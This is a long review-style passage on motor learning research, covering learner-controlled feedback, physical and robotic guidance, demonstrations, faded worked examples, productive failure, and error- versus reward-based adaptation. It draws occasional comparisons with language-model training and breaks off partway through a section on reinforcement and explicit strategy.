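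Before correction for publication bias, the pooled results for giving learners a choice look much better than those for reduced feedback frequency. The analysis by Wang and colleagues found a benefit on later tests. McKay's thesis pooled 56 experiments on choices of all kinds during practice, and people who had a choice did 0.43 standard deviations better on tests at least a day later. But the published experiments averaged 0.53 and the unpublished ones 0.004. After a correction for the tendency of significant results to get published, the overall estimate fell to 0.13 and was no longer significant. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha, Hussien and colleagues, 2022), the published version of this analysis, described the literature as underpowered, biased and lacking evidential value.

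McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2022) then reanalysed that literature together with experiments that tried to raise learners' expectations of success. They estimated the average statistical power at 6%, with an interval from 5 to 13%. An experiment will produce a significant result 5% of the time even when there is no effect, so these studies were barely more likely to produce one than if the effects they tested did not exist. More recent experiments by St. Germain (2023), in *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, also found no learning benefit from choosing when to receive feedback.

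*A Study on the Effects of Different Self‐Controlled Feedback Methods* (2025) reports a table tennis experiment in which players who controlled their own feedback did better than a control group on a complex serve 24 hours later, but not on a simple one. The paper interprets this as a comparison between feedback and no feedback, so the result is better evidence about whether feedback helps than about who should control it. The difference between the two serves agrees with the idea that people need outside information most when a skill is hard.

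McKay raises a more practical objection to the whole design, which is that no coach gives one athlete feedback at moments chosen by another. In practice, the alternative to letting the learner choose is letting the instructor choose, and few experiments have compared the two. A novice coach might choose worse than the learner, and an experienced one might choose better. The physiotherapists in the interview study recommended deciding the schedule themselves, and none suggested leaving it to the patient.

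## What happens when a learner is guided through the movement and the guidance is removed?

KR arrives after an attempt is over, so it does not change that attempt. A golfer who will hear the distance afterwards still has to decide how hard to hit the ball. Other kinds of help change the attempt as it happens. An instructor can hold the golfer's arms, a mechanical stop can halt a lever exactly at its target, and a robot can steer the hand along a path. Researchers call this physical guidance, or haptic guidance when a programmed device supplies the force. A screen can also give concurrent feedback, showing people their error while they can still correct it.

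Guided practice can produce accurate movements while teaching very little. If a stop halts the lever at the target, the error is zero on every attempt, whether or not the learner knows where the target is. The learner never experiences an overshoot or has to correct one, much as a model under teacher forcing never has to continue from its own mistake. People often perform worse once the guidance is removed. It is harder to say whether they would have learned more without it, and the answer seems to depend on the task and the learner.

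### Guidance and KR in one experiment

Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, directly compared physical guidance with knowledge of results (KR). People practised movements to a target with one or the other, given either frequently or on a faded schedule. The group given frequent physical guidance did worst on the retention test. On the transfer test, people who had practised with frequent guidance or frequent KR moved less accurately than those who had practised on the faded schedules.

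Frequent guidance damaged retention more than frequent knowledge of results (KR) did, which suggests that the frequency of help was not all that mattered. Winstein and colleagues took their results to support the guidance hypothesis, which implies that the more strongly help steers people, the more harm it can do when they rely on it. But everyone in this design received some help, so the experiment cannot show that guidance is worse than no help. People on the faded schedules also made some practice attempts without help, which let them rehearse for the test.

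### Seeing the error as it happens

Akizuki, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning*, found a clear reversal with a live display. People squeezed a cylinder with a force of 100, then 400, then 250 grams, holding each for ten seconds. During twelve practice attempts, one group of 14 watched a line showing their force alongside a line showing the target. Another 14 squeezed in front of a blank screen and saw the same two lines for thirty seconds afterwards. Both groups had the same information for the same length of time, so the comparison is cleaner than in most experiments on feedback frequency.

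The people with the live display made much smaller errors throughout practice. A week later, when nobody had a display, their average error score was 11.0, against 6.7 for those who had practised with a blank screen and seen the lines afterwards, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. This fits the guidance hypothesis, but the blank-screen group had also practised under almost the same conditions as the test.

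A third group of 14 chose before each attempt when to see the lines. They picked the live display for 61% of attempts in the first third of practice and 29% in the last third. Their error a week later was 5.2, not significantly different from 6.7, so a lot of live feedback early on did no visible harm. But in a second experiment, people who had to follow someone else's choices did worse than those who chose (8.6 against 4.9). The schedule alone therefore doesn't explain the good result, though experiments on learner choice have a poor record, which calls for caution.

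Live feedback has helped in other tasks. Akizuki and colleagues cite one experiment in which it helped people learn to row on a realistic simulator, and another in which it particularly helped less skilled people learn to shift their weight. The blindfolded learners in Fujii and colleagues' study also did better after hearing a live tone on every attempt. A beginner learning a complicated movement may not be able to tell from feedback given afterwards which part went wrong.

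### Robots that steer the hand

In *Self-Control of Haptic Assistance for Motor Learning*, Williams, Tseung and Carnahan (2017) had 45 adults trace a curve with a stylus in their non-dominant hand. When assistance was on, a motor pulled the stylus back towards the curve, more strongly the further it strayed. One group of 15 practised without assistance. A second group of 15 decided before each of twelve practice blocks whether to switch it on, and did so for 36% of blocks on average. Each person in the third group received assistance on the blocks that a partner in the second group had chosen. After each attempt, everyone saw the line they had traced and how long it had taken. The groups did not differ significantly during practice or in the unassisted tests ten minutes and about a day later (p = 0.074).

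Among the people who chose their own assistance, the five who used the most did worse on both tests than the nine who used less. Their partners received assistance on exactly the same blocks, but those who got a lot did about as well as those who got little. It therefore seems more likely that struggling people asked for more help than that the help harmed them. One participant reported asking for more after noticing too many deviations from the curve. These subgroups are tiny, though, so neither comparison deserves much weight.

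*It Pays to Go Off-Track* reports a related experiment in which some people traced a curve with forces that reduced their errors and others with forces that enlarged them. Practising with enlarged errors helped people learn, as we would expect if they learn by feeling errors and correcting them. People who practised with reduced errors hardly got better at staying on the curve by themselves. They strayed far enough to trigger the device for 45% of each attempt in the first quarter of practice and 43% in the last.

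Robotic guidance seems more useful for learning when to act. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* reports that forces from a joystick helped children learn to steer a real wheelchair, and cites an earlier experiment in which a robot helped less skilled people learn a pinball game. A driver has to start turning before reaching a bend, and a well-timed push can show when. The paper also cites experiments in which guidance helped people reproduce the timing of a complex curve but not its shape.

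The amount of guidance may matter too. *Effect of Physical Guidance on Learning a Tracking Task in Children* compared guidance on 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of attempts in children with cerebral palsy affecting one side of the body. On the retention test, children guided on 75% of attempts made fewer errors than those guided on every attempt or on none. They did not differ significantly from the 50% group, so the best proportion remains uncertain.

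### A fading ghost at the piano

Hsieh, Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Adaptive Ghost Instructors*, tested adaptive guidance in virtual reality. Thirty people, half of them with some piano experience, each learned two 12-second melodies with the right hand while following a translucent ghost hand on the keyboard. For one melody, the ghost stayed at 50% opacity. For the other, its opacity varied with the player's recent errors:

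```
error   = 1 − (0.7 × pitch score + 0.2 × timing score + 0.1 × fingering score)
opacity = 0.08 + 0.72 × error (smoothed over about a second)
```

Someone who played every note wrong would see the ghost at 80% opacity, and someone who played perfectly would see it at 8%. Participants repeated each half of the melody ten times and then the whole melody ten times. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions and the choice of melody across participants. They tested everyone without the ghost immediately after practice and again after ten minutes of Sudoku. The table gives average scores in per cent.

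| Measure | Constant ghost, at once | Constant ghost, 10 minutes later | Adaptive ghost, at once | Adaptive ghost, 10 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pitch | 96.8 | 87.8 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Correct fingering | 88.2 | 76.7 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| Timing accuracy | 55.0 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 46.8 |

Across the two tests, pitch and fingering were significantly better after practice with the adaptive ghost. Timing did not differ significantly.

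The evidence that constant guidance made people forget more is weaker than the table suggests. Hsieh and colleagues report that pitch accuracy fell by 9.0 ± 4.8 points and fingering accuracy by 11.4 ± 5.7. If the second number in each pair is a standard error, as elsewhere in the paper, both falls are of borderline statistical significance. Several people who had practised with the constant ghost also played the melody an octave too high on the later test. The keyboard was virtual, so they had no physical keys to help them find the right octave. If three of the thirty people got every pitch wrong for this reason, the average would drop by nearly ten points, enough to account for the whole fall in pitch accuracy.

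The conditions also differed in ways other than fading. A faint ghost hides less of the keyboard, and the smoothing delayed the ghost's return after a mistake by half a second to a second, which gave players a chance to correct themselves. The opacity formula also doesn't fit the results very well. A player who hit the right notes on time with entirely the wrong fingers would have an error of 0.1 and see the ghost at only 15% opacity, yet fingering showed one of the largest benefits.

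People did slightly better with the adaptive ghost during practice too, whereas the guidance hypothesis predicts that people with constant guidance do better during practice and worse on the test. The adaptive ghost may simply have been easier to learn from. A third condition, with a ghost fixed at the adaptive ghost's average opacity, would have shown whether the adaptation mattered.

### Dependence or specificity?

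According to the dependence account, these losses occur because help stops people from developing their own sense of the movement. The rival account is that feedback becomes part of the task. Proteau and colleagues proposed a broader version, called specificity of practice, which covers any information people use to control a movement, whether or not an instructor or machine supplies it. For example, someone who practises reaching while watching their hand may lose accuracy in the dark.

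Researchers also disagree about how reliance on sensory information changes with practice. In *Specificity versus variability*, Tremblay, Welsh and Elliott contrast schema theory, which predicts that people need less of this information as they develop a stored program for the movement, with specificity, which predicts that they rely on the information more. *Bimanual Coordination Learning with Different Augmented Feedback Modalities and Information Types* cites an aiming experiment by Proteau and colleagues in which removing feedback hurt performance more in people who had more practice.

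Two experiments in *Specificity of practice* complicate the dependence account. People bent and straightened an arm to reproduce a set pattern, either with or without sight of the limb, and received KR after 100% or 33% of attempts. Everyone then took a test without sight or KR. Among those who had practised with sight, performance fell more in the 33% group than in the 100% group. The opposite should have happened if less KR encouraged people to develop their own sense of the movement. The 33% group seems to have made up for the missing KR by relying more on what they saw. In the second experiment, people made either 54 or 396 practice attempts, and the drop was larger after more practice.

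But a change in conditions does not always cause a loss. In *Specificity of learning in a video-aiming task*, thirty people practised aiming with full visual information about the movement, with weak visual information, or with only the target visible. Both full and weak information made aiming more accurate during practice. When everyone was then tested with only the target visible, the people who had practised with full information became much more variable, while those who had practised with weak information did not.

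*Sensor-based augmented visual feedback for coordination training in healthy adults* suggests why a strong signal might do more harm. Someone combining two sources of information should give more weight to the more precise one. Suppose a display shows the position of the hand with a typical error of 1 cm, while the learner can feel it with a typical error of 4 cm. If the errors are independent, the best weight for the display is:

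```
weight on display = (1 / 1²) / (1 / 1² + 1 / 4²) ≈ 0.94
```

When the display disappears, the learner has to rely on a sense that had only 6% of the weight. If the display had been as imprecise as the learner's own sense, each would have had half. Under this calculation, dependence is a sensible response to good information, whether the information comes from sight or from a training device.

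Specificity cannot be the whole explanation. In *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, the people who practised with error-enlarging forces also faced different conditions on the test. If any mismatch between practice and test did harm, they should have done worse too, but they learned better. This suggests that the chance to experience and correct errors matters separately.

### Is this evidence firmer than the evidence on feedback frequency?

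The evidence on guidance is somewhat firmer on one point: people can look much more skilled with constant help than they are without it. The effect in the squeezing experiment was about four times the 0.22 standard deviations that Marschall and colleagues found for reduced feedback on delayed tests. The mechanism is also easier to see, because a physical stop or a steering robot directly prevents errors, while feedback given afterwards does not. But the groups were about as small as those in a typical experiment on feedback frequency, so the true effect is probably smaller than the one reported. No pooled analysis as large as the one McKay and colleagues carried out on feedback frequency supports any of these results.

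The evidence that people learn less with guidance than without it is no stronger. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference, and the children with cerebral palsy learned more when guided on most attempts than when not guided at all. A large drop in performance when help ends doesn't show whether guidance reduced learning. Hsieh and colleagues describe an experiment in which a teacher and a learner jointly controlled one virtual body. The shared control sped up learning, but performance fell further when it ended than it did among people who had practised alone.

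## What do people learn from demonstrations, and when should practice begin?

A demonstration helps before an attempt, which the learner then makes alone. A golfer who has just watched an expert putt can still miss and correct the miss. Demonstrations therefore avoid the main drawback of steering a learner's hands. How much they teach depends on what researchers measure, because adults tend to copy the form of a movement more readily than they achieve its result.

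### Form and outcome

In *Observational modeling effects for movement dynamics and movement outcome measures*, Ashford, Bennett and Davids (2006) pooled 64 studies to compare people who watched demonstrations and practised with people who only practised. They separated measures of form, such as how closely someone's limbs followed the demonstrator's, from measures of outcome, such as accuracy or speed. Demonstrations improved form by 0.77 standard deviations but outcome by only 0.17.

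Both benefits varied with the task. The table gives them in standard deviations, with margins of error.

| Kind of task | Example | Benefit for form | Benefit for outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | Basketball free throw | 0.56 ± 0.29 | 0.10 ± 0.10 |
| Continuous movement | Ski simulator | 1.01 ± 0.43 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |
| Sequence of actions | Knocking down barriers in order | 1.62 ± 0.67 | 0.61 ± 0.27 |

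Ashford and colleagues suggest that demonstrations improve outcomes when only a particular movement can achieve the goal. Many different throwing actions can put a basketball through the hoop, so copying one of them closely doesn't guarantee a basket. But in a six-part sequence, copying the parts in the right order completes most of the task.

Results excluded from the averages support this explanation. Ashford and colleagues removed extreme results until the rest were statistically consistent. They removed nine of the 72 results on outcome, all unusually large. Three of the nine came from Roshal's experiments on tying knots, where demonstrations improved outcomes by between 1.1 and 3.8 standard deviations. A knot holds only if the rope takes the right path, so form and outcome are almost the same thing. The figure of 0.17 probably understates how much demonstrations can improve outcomes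 on tasks like this.

The analysis has other weaknesses. The figure of 1.62 for sequences comes from just three results, covering 102 people. Some studies had no practice-only group, so Ashford and colleagues used an average from the studies that did. More seriously, they measured improvement during practice because few of the studies had tested retention. So we can't tell from this analysis how much of the benefit lasted.

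The rule that people learn form more than results from demonstrations holds for adults but not for children. In a second analysis, *Developmental effects influencing observational modelling*, Ashford, Davids and Bennett (2007) found that demonstrations improved adults' form by 0.80 standard deviations but did not improve their outcomes (−0.02). Children's outcomes improved by 0.48, while their gain in form, 0.24, was not significant.

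Most of this research also comes from artificial settings. *The applied model for the use of observation*, a 2012 review by Ste-Marie and colleagues, covers close to 100 articles on observation and reports that over 80% of the skill-training studies among them took place in laboratories.

The theory behind the 2006 analysis gives a reason to demonstrate first. Scully and Newell proposed that observers pick up relative motion, or how the limbs move in relation to one another. A beginner needs a workable pattern of coordination before it makes sense to adjust force or speed. A demonstration supplies that pattern, so it should help most at the start, while later refinement should depend more on practice and KR. The pooled results agree with the theory about what observers pick up, but they do not test its claim about timing, because Ashford and colleagues did not compare beginners with more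 advanced learners.

### Before practice, during it, or both

Weeks and Anderson (2000) tested timing directly in *The interaction of observational learning with overt practice*, showing three groups videos of an expert performing a short action. One group watched every video before practising, another watched one video before practising and another after every three attempts, and the third combined the two schedules. *The Effect of All Pre-Practice, Interspersed and Combination Observation Methods on Learning* (2009) repeated the design with 30 male beginners learning an overhead volleyball serve. Over 30 practice serves, the schedules are as follows.

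| Schedule | Demonstrations before the first serve | Demonstrations during practice | Serves after the last demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Spread | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Combined | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Weeks and Anderson assessed form during practice, immediately afterwards and 48 hours later. The combined group scored highest each time, the group that saw every demonstration beforehand came second, and the group that saw spread-out demonstrations came last. In the volleyball experiment, too, the combined group retained the form of the serve best after 48 hours. Both experiments also assessed accuracy, but the reported advantages were in form.

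People on the spread schedule had seen the action only once when they began, so they may have spent their early attempts practising a poor version of it. People on the combined schedule started with a better idea of the action and could compare later demonstrations with what they had just done. They also finished with a long run of attempts on their own, much like the test. The schedules differ in all these ways, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The volleyball study had about ten people per group, so the ranking could easily change in a replication.

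Other researchers have replaced some of the practice with watching. In 2000, Shea and colleagues compared people who only practised with people who divided their time between practising and observing. Those who also observed did about as well on a retention test, despite practising less, and did better on a transfer test. *Mixing it up a little* describes an experiment in which people spent 25% of their trials practising and 75% watching. They learned more than people who only practised or only watched, both in their deliberate strategy and in their after-effects, which are changes in automatic movement planning that remain when a person stops using the strategy. Earlier work by the same laboratory had found that watching alone taught the strategy but produced no after-effects. A small amount of practice therefore seems to have changed what people could learn from watching.

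These findings can be reconciled with the poor results of spread demonstrations because the experiments made different comparisons. Weeks and Anderson gave everyone demonstrations and varied the timing, while Shea and colleagues tested whether watching could replace some practice. Together, the experiments suggest that alternating between watching and practicing is at least as good as practice alone, but that beginners do better if they see the action several times before they start alternating.

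### Watching experts and watching learners

An expert shows an observer what the movement should look like, while watching another learner make errors and try to fix them may teach the observer to recognise errors. Proteau and Andrieux's *Observational Learning* cites several studies in which observers identified the key positions and timings of a task without trial and error. An expert would presumably display those features most clearly.

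But a demonstration can be too uniform. In *Specificity in practice benefits learning in novice models*, Buchanan and Dean (2010) had novices demonstrate a movement and used verbal instructions to control how much their attempts varied. The demonstrators learned more when their practice was more specific, while the observers learned more when the demonstrations varied. Someone who sees only one version of a movement may not be able to tell which parts of it matter. Rohbanfard and Proteau (2011) reported that people learned better from watching both an expert and a novice than from watching only one of them, which suggests that it helps to have a correct version to compare the errors with.

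Research on written problems gives a better idea of the size of the benefit. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 42 papers that compared studying incorrect solutions with studying correct ones or solving problems. Studying incorrect solutions had an advantage of 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The advantage was larger when students received an explanation of the error or had to explain it themselves, which suggests that seeing a mistake is not much use to learners who don't know what went wrong.

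### Worked examples in algebra

Solving equations is much closer to what language models do than playing golf is. Psychologists call a problem printed with its full solution a worked example, and a typical SFT item has the same form.

In 1985, Sweller and Cooper reported five experiments on algebra. In the first, with school and university students, more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at distinguishing equations that looked alike but needed different methods. Sweller and Cooper concluded that skill in algebra depends on a large stock of schemas, which are remembered problem types and their solutions. The other four experiments tested whether students build this stock faster by studying solutions than by searching for them. Students got through worked examples much faster than they solved conventional problems. They then solved similar problems faster and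 with fewer mathematical errors.

In the last experiment, students in both conditions studied for the same length of time. Matuschak reports in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving* that those who had studied examples took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors. The advantage disappeared when the test problems had a different structure. Someone who has studied the solution to 4(x − 3) + 2 = 22 should be quick to solve 5(x − 1) + 3 = 28, which takes the same steps. In 4(x − 3) + 2x = 18, the unknown appears twice, so the student has to expand the bracket and collect terms, which the example doesn't show how to do.

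Sweller attributed the benefit of worked examples to the limits of attention. A novice who does not know the method has to keep the goal in mind, try possible moves and check whether each one brings the goal closer. The novice can reach the right answer this way and still be unable to say what kind of problem it was. A worked example removes the search, so the novice can attend to the pattern.

### Removing the solution step by step

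If examples suit beginners but everyone eventually has to solve problems alone, a teacher needs a way to move students from one to the other. In *From Example Study to Problem Solving*, Renkl, Atkinson and Maier proposed removing the worked steps gradually, much as faded feedback removes an instructor's reports. The student studies a complete example, then a series of examples with more and more steps missing, and finally a problem with no steps filled in. The table shows this for one equation, 4(x − 3) + 2 = 22, though in a real lesson the numbers would change each time.

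| Stage | Steps the student sees | Steps the student supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 4(x − 3) = 20, then x − 3 = 5, then x = 8 | None |
| Last step removed | 4(x − 3) = 20, then x − 3 = 5 | x = 8 |
| Last two steps removed | 4(x − 3) = 20 | x − 3 = 5, then x = 8 |
| Unaided problem | None | All three |

At the second stage, the student only has to add 3 to both sides. At the third, the student has to recognize that dividing by 4 comes next, do the division, and continue from the result. An error in the division now leads to a wrong final answer, so students begin to see the effects of their own mistakes while there are still few steps to get wrong. This version removes the last step first. A teacher could instead remove the first step first, but the student would then have to choose how to begin before having completed any solution.

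Renkl and colleagues compared fading with the usual method of following each complete example with a complete problem. Fading led to better results on problems similar to those the students had studied. It did not clearly help with problems that called for something new, the same limitation Sweller and Cooper had found. In later work with Atkinson, Renkl argued that fading works because a task demands less of students' attention as they learn it, so they can do more of the solving without becoming overloaded.

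A fixed schedule does not adjust to how fast each student learns. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, added worked examples to a computer tutor. One version removed worked steps only as each student showed that they understood them. A laboratory experiment and a classroom experiment both gave some evidence that students learned more from this adaptive version than from fading on a fixed schedule or from ordinary problem solving with the tutor. High-school students learning to analyse electrical circuits also did better on retention and transfer when they took on another step only after succeeding at the previous attempt, and they did not need more time or material.

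The circuit experiment is stronger evidence for adapting help to recent errors than the piano experiment with the ghost hand, because it compared two ways of gradually withdrawing help.

### When examples stop helping

Support that helps novices, such as worked examples, can hinder more advanced learners. Kalyuga and colleagues reviewed evidence for this in 2003 and called it the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows how to solve 4(x − 3) + 2 = 22 would get some practice from solving it. Reading the solution teaches them little, and they have to use attention to match each printed step to a method they remember.

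Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues that found the same effect across 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Students who knew little about a subject learned more with a lot of support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those who already knew a lot learned more with little support, by 0.428. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

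The challenge point framework makes a similar prediction about feedback, but the evidence for expertise reversal is better. In this analysis, support helped novices but hindered more advanced students, rather than merely becoming unnecessary, so a teacher who keeps giving full examples for too long may do harm. However, the studies classify students by what they already know, and no natural boundary separates novices from advanced students. The result supports reducing examples as skill grows, but a teacher can't use it to decide when to remove the next step.

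### Attempting problems before instruction

Some researchers think even novices should begin with problems. In Kapur's method, productive failure, students first try to solve a problem they have not learned to solve. For example, a class might try to invent a measure of how consistently a footballer scores before being taught standard deviation. Most students fail, but they produce several partial solutions. The teacher then compares these with the standard solution and explains what each one misses.

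Kapur and a colleague later pooled 53 studies that compared attempting problems before instruction with the reverse order. Students who attempted problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of conceptual understanding and transfer, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.51. On tests of procedures, the difference was effectively zero (−0.03). Children in second to fifth grade did slightly better with instruction first, perhaps because they knew too little to produce useful attempts. Instruction first also worked better for general skills such as designing a fair experiment.

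This conflicts less than it seems to with the research on worked examples, because the two literatures mostly measure different things. Worked examples mainly help students carry out a known procedure on familiar problems, and attempting problems first gave no advantage there. Attempting problems first did help students understand why a method works and use it on other kinds of problems, where Sweller and Cooper's students gained nothing from examples. Students in productive failure experiments also see a demonstration of the correct solution after they have tried, so these experiments don't support leaving novices to practise without one.

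The size of the advantage is open to dispute. The search began with articles that cited a handful of papers on productive failure, so it may have missed work by sceptics. Also, 85 of the 166 comparisons did not assign students at random. In those, one group might also have had a different teacher, extra prompts or a different style of lesson.

Kapur and others argue that many null results come from weak versions of the method, and the analysis did find larger effects where researchers followed the method's design principles more closely. But the randomized comparisons followed only 32% of those principles on average, while the non-randomized ones followed 77%, so the most faithful versions were mostly tested without randomization. A critic could reply that the extra benefit came from better teaching in general, such as discussion that builds on students' own ideas, and not from the order.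 Only randomized experiments in which both groups receive that kind of teaching could settle this.

The analysis also gives an estimate of 0.87 after a correction for publication bias, but that estimate deserves little weight. Such corrections normally make an effect smaller, and this one raised it from 0.36. The method uses only the statistically significant results. When the true effect varies between studies, as it apparently does here, those results come disproportionately from the studies with large effects. The uncorrected 0.36 is the better estimate for the literature as a whole.

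Other researchers defend giving instruction first when material is hard. In 2020, Ashman and colleagues argued that the benefit of attempting problems first shrinks as material becomes more complex, with more connected pieces of information to consider at once. This agrees with Sweller's account of attention, in which a student overwhelmed by a problem is unlikely to notice anything useful about why the attempt failed.

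Students may not need to make the failed attempts themselves. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021) compared students who attempted problems before a lesson with students who watched someone else do the same. Observers with more prior knowledge gained more conceptual understanding from the lesson, but prior knowledge made no such difference for students who made their own attempts. If watching a failed attempt can prepare someone for a lesson, part of the benefit must come from the contrast between wrong and right solutions, regardless of who produced the wrong ones.

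### How far "demonstrate first, practise second" holds

The case for demonstrating first is strongest when few approaches work and a beginner would rarely succeed alone, as with tying a bowline or solving an unfamiliar type of equation. The case is much weaker for free throws, since people make about as many baskets with practice alone as they do when they see a demonstration first. It is also much weaker for students who already know enough to make a sensible attempt and learn from its failure.

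Alternating between demonstrations and practice seems to work as well as finishing all the demonstrations first, and sometimes better, provided that learners have seen enough to make a reasonable first attempt. In Weeks and Anderson's experiment, the group that saw every demonstration before practising came second to the group that saw half of them after starting to practise. In algebra, Renkl and colleagues' students did better when the examples gradually turned into problems.

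Studies with thousands of participants have found that novices learn better with more support and advanced learners with less, with effects of around half a standard deviation in each case. The evidence on when to show demonstrations in motor practice is weaker, since it comes from a few small experiments that reported benefits in movement form. These experiments are also tiny in scale compared with SFT. Weeks and Anderson showed learners at most ten videos before practice, so their results cannot establish whether three passes over nine million examples is too many.

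## Do people learn differently from corrections and from rewards?

Once learners move from watching to making their own attempts, they can get two kinds of feedback. An error correction gives the direction and size of a miss, such as "ten centimetres short". A reward shows only whether the attempt succeeded, or how good it was. Knowledge of results (KR) can be either, though most experiments on feedback frequency used corrections.

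People seem to learn partly different things from corrections and rewards, probably through partly separate processes. Some experiments also suggest that a skill lasts longer if people practise with rewards after learning it from corrections. That evidence is limited, and much of the benefit may come from a deliberate strategy.

### Reaching with a rotated cursor

Researchers often study this with a reaching task. A person moves a hand hidden under a screen to shoot a cursor through a target. A computer then rotates the cursor's path, say 30° to the left, so the person has to reach 30° to the right to hit the target.

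Someone who sees the cursor miss by 30° knows which way to change the next reach and roughly by how much. Simple models of this process have one term for what the person remembers and another for what the latest error teaches:

```
new adjustment = A × old adjustment + B × error
```

Suppose A is 0.98 and B is 0.2. The first miss of 30° produces an adjustment of 6°, which then grows to about 27°. At that point, the 2% that the person forgets between attempts cancels out what they learn from the remaining error. Todorov, Capps and colleagues (2019), in *The interplay between cerebellum and basal ganglia in motor adaptation*, give this balance as the usual explanation for why people stop slightly short of full correction. The forgetting also means that if the person stopped seeing errors, the adjustment would shrink to about 8° within 60 attempts.

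If the person cannot see the cursor and only hears a tone after a hit, a miss no longer shows which way to adjust. They have to vary their reaches until one succeeds and then repeat it. If the rotation is so large that every reach misses, they have nothing to repeat, much as GRPO gets no learning signal when every rollout fails.

### What each signal changes

Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, avoided this problem by increasing the rotation by only 1° every 40 attempts, up to 8°. The target was 6° wide, so someone who had been hitting its centre would still hit it after each increase. One group saw the cursor throughout the reach, another group saw it for a fifth of a second at the end, and the third group never saw it. In all three groups, the target exploded after a hit.

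The people who learned from rewards alone, without ever seeing the cursor, changed their reaches by 7.5°, about as much as those who always saw it (7.6°), but the two groups had learned different things. Before and after training, Izawa and Shadmehr asked people to reach with the right hand and then point with the left to where the right hand had been. After training, those who had always seen the cursor pointed 8.8° too far left. Those who had learned from rewards alone still knew where their hand had been. Izawa and Shadmehr concluded that corrections had changed what people expected a movement to do, while rewards had changed only which movement they chose.

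In another experiment with 27 people, the adjustment also spread less to other targets when people had learned from rewards alone. Learning that the cursor goes to the left helps a person at any nearby target more than learning only that a particular reach succeeds.

People who briefly saw the cursor at the end of each reach misjudged their hand's position by an intermediate amount. Izawa and Shadmehr fitted a model and estimated that, with the cursor always visible, corrections accounted for 7.8° of the change and rewards for 0.3°. With the brief view, corrections accounted for 4.5° and rewards for 3.3°. People therefore seem to rely more on rewards when corrections are poor, just as they should give less weight to an imprecise display.

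Those shares depend heavily on the model. Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, point out that the same aim minimised error and maximised the chance of a hit in this experiment, which makes it hard to tell which signal people were following. The groups in the original comparison of hand position were also small, with seven people each. But the pointing test did not measure aim, so the overlap between minimising error and maximising hits does not explain why only some people misjudged where their hand was.

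Research on patients also suggests separate processes. Todorov and colleagues describe an experiment by Gutierrez-Garralda and colleagues in which people threw balls at a target while looking through a prism. When the prism shifted the view sideways, people with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease adapted as well as healthy people did. Another prism mirrored the view, so a throw that landed to the right appeared to land to the left, and correcting for the visible error would make the next throw worse. Healthy people still adapted, but the patients did not. Both diseases damage the basal ganglia, brain structures that researchers associate with learning from reward, while they associate learning from corrections with the cerebellum. Todorov and colleagues stress that this division is a hypothesis.

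*Isolating error-based and reward-based learning in a real-world task via gradual perturbations* (2026) reports a similar separation in a more realistic task, a virtual-reality pool game. Thirty-two people played it in two sessions, one with corrections and one with rewards. The results suggest that the same person can rely mainly on error-based or reward-based learning, depending on the feedback.

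### Corrections first, then rewards

*Overcoming motor "forgetting" through reinforcement of learned actions* (Shmuelof, Huang and colleagues, 2012) reports the closest human counterpart to a switch from imitation to reinforcement. All participants first adapted to a rotation while they could see the cursor. One group then continued this way, while the other could no longer see the cursor and learned only whether each reach had succeeded. Todorov and colleagues describe the schedule.

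| Phase | Attempts | Group that kept the cursor | Group that switched to rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | Accurate cursor | Accurate cursor |
| Adaptation | 60 | 30° rotation | 30° rotation |
| Further practice | 80 | 30° rotation, cursor and success signal | 30° rotation, success signal only |
| Larger rotation | 30 | 45° rotation | 45° rotation |
| Memory test | 60 or 100 | False cursor that always hits | False cursor that always hits |
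| Return to normal | 40 | Accurate cursor | Accurate cursor |

The groups performed about equally well during the further practice. The larger rotation then moved both groups away from the 30° reach, so anyone who later returned to it would have to do so from memory. In the memory test, the cursor went straight to the target wherever the hand went, so people saw no errors to correct and their reaches could drift towards whatever had become normal for them.

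The people who had always seen the cursor drifted back towards their original, straight reach, as the equation above predicts, while those who had practised with rewards alone drifted back to the 30° reach. Shmuelof and colleagues proposed that people have a fast process that learns from errors and soon forgets, and a slower one that learns from success and forgets less.

The groups overlapped somewhat, since some of the people who had received both signals drifted back to the original reach while others kept the new one. Hearing about success was evidently not enough for everyone, and removing the cursor may have mattered because it stopped people from relying on corrections. A mismatch between practice and test probably doesn't explain the forgetting, because a cursor was visible in the test and the people who forgot were those who had practised with one.

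The experiment has an important limitation as a model of language model training because an error vector is not a demonstration. In the adaptation phase, people made their own reaches and saw how those reaches had missed. In SFT, a model receives someone else's complete answer and gets no feedback on answers of its own. In RL terms, both phases of the experiment were on-policy, and only the amount of information in the feedback changed. The reward phase also preserved a reach that people had already learned, whereas developers use RL to make a model succeed more often. The memory test came soon after practice, so it provides little evidence about what people would have remembered a week later.

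### Is the lasting part a deliberate strategy?

In *The relationship between reinforcement and explicit control during visuomotor adaptation*, Codol, Holland and Galea (2018) repeated the comparison with 80 people and a 20° rotation. Everyone first made 75 attempts with the cursor. Half then made 200 attempts with only a sound after each hit, and the other half made 200 with both the sound and the cursor. Next, the researchers told half of each group to carry on as they were and the other half to stop aiming away from the target, and everyone made 200 more attempts without any feedback.

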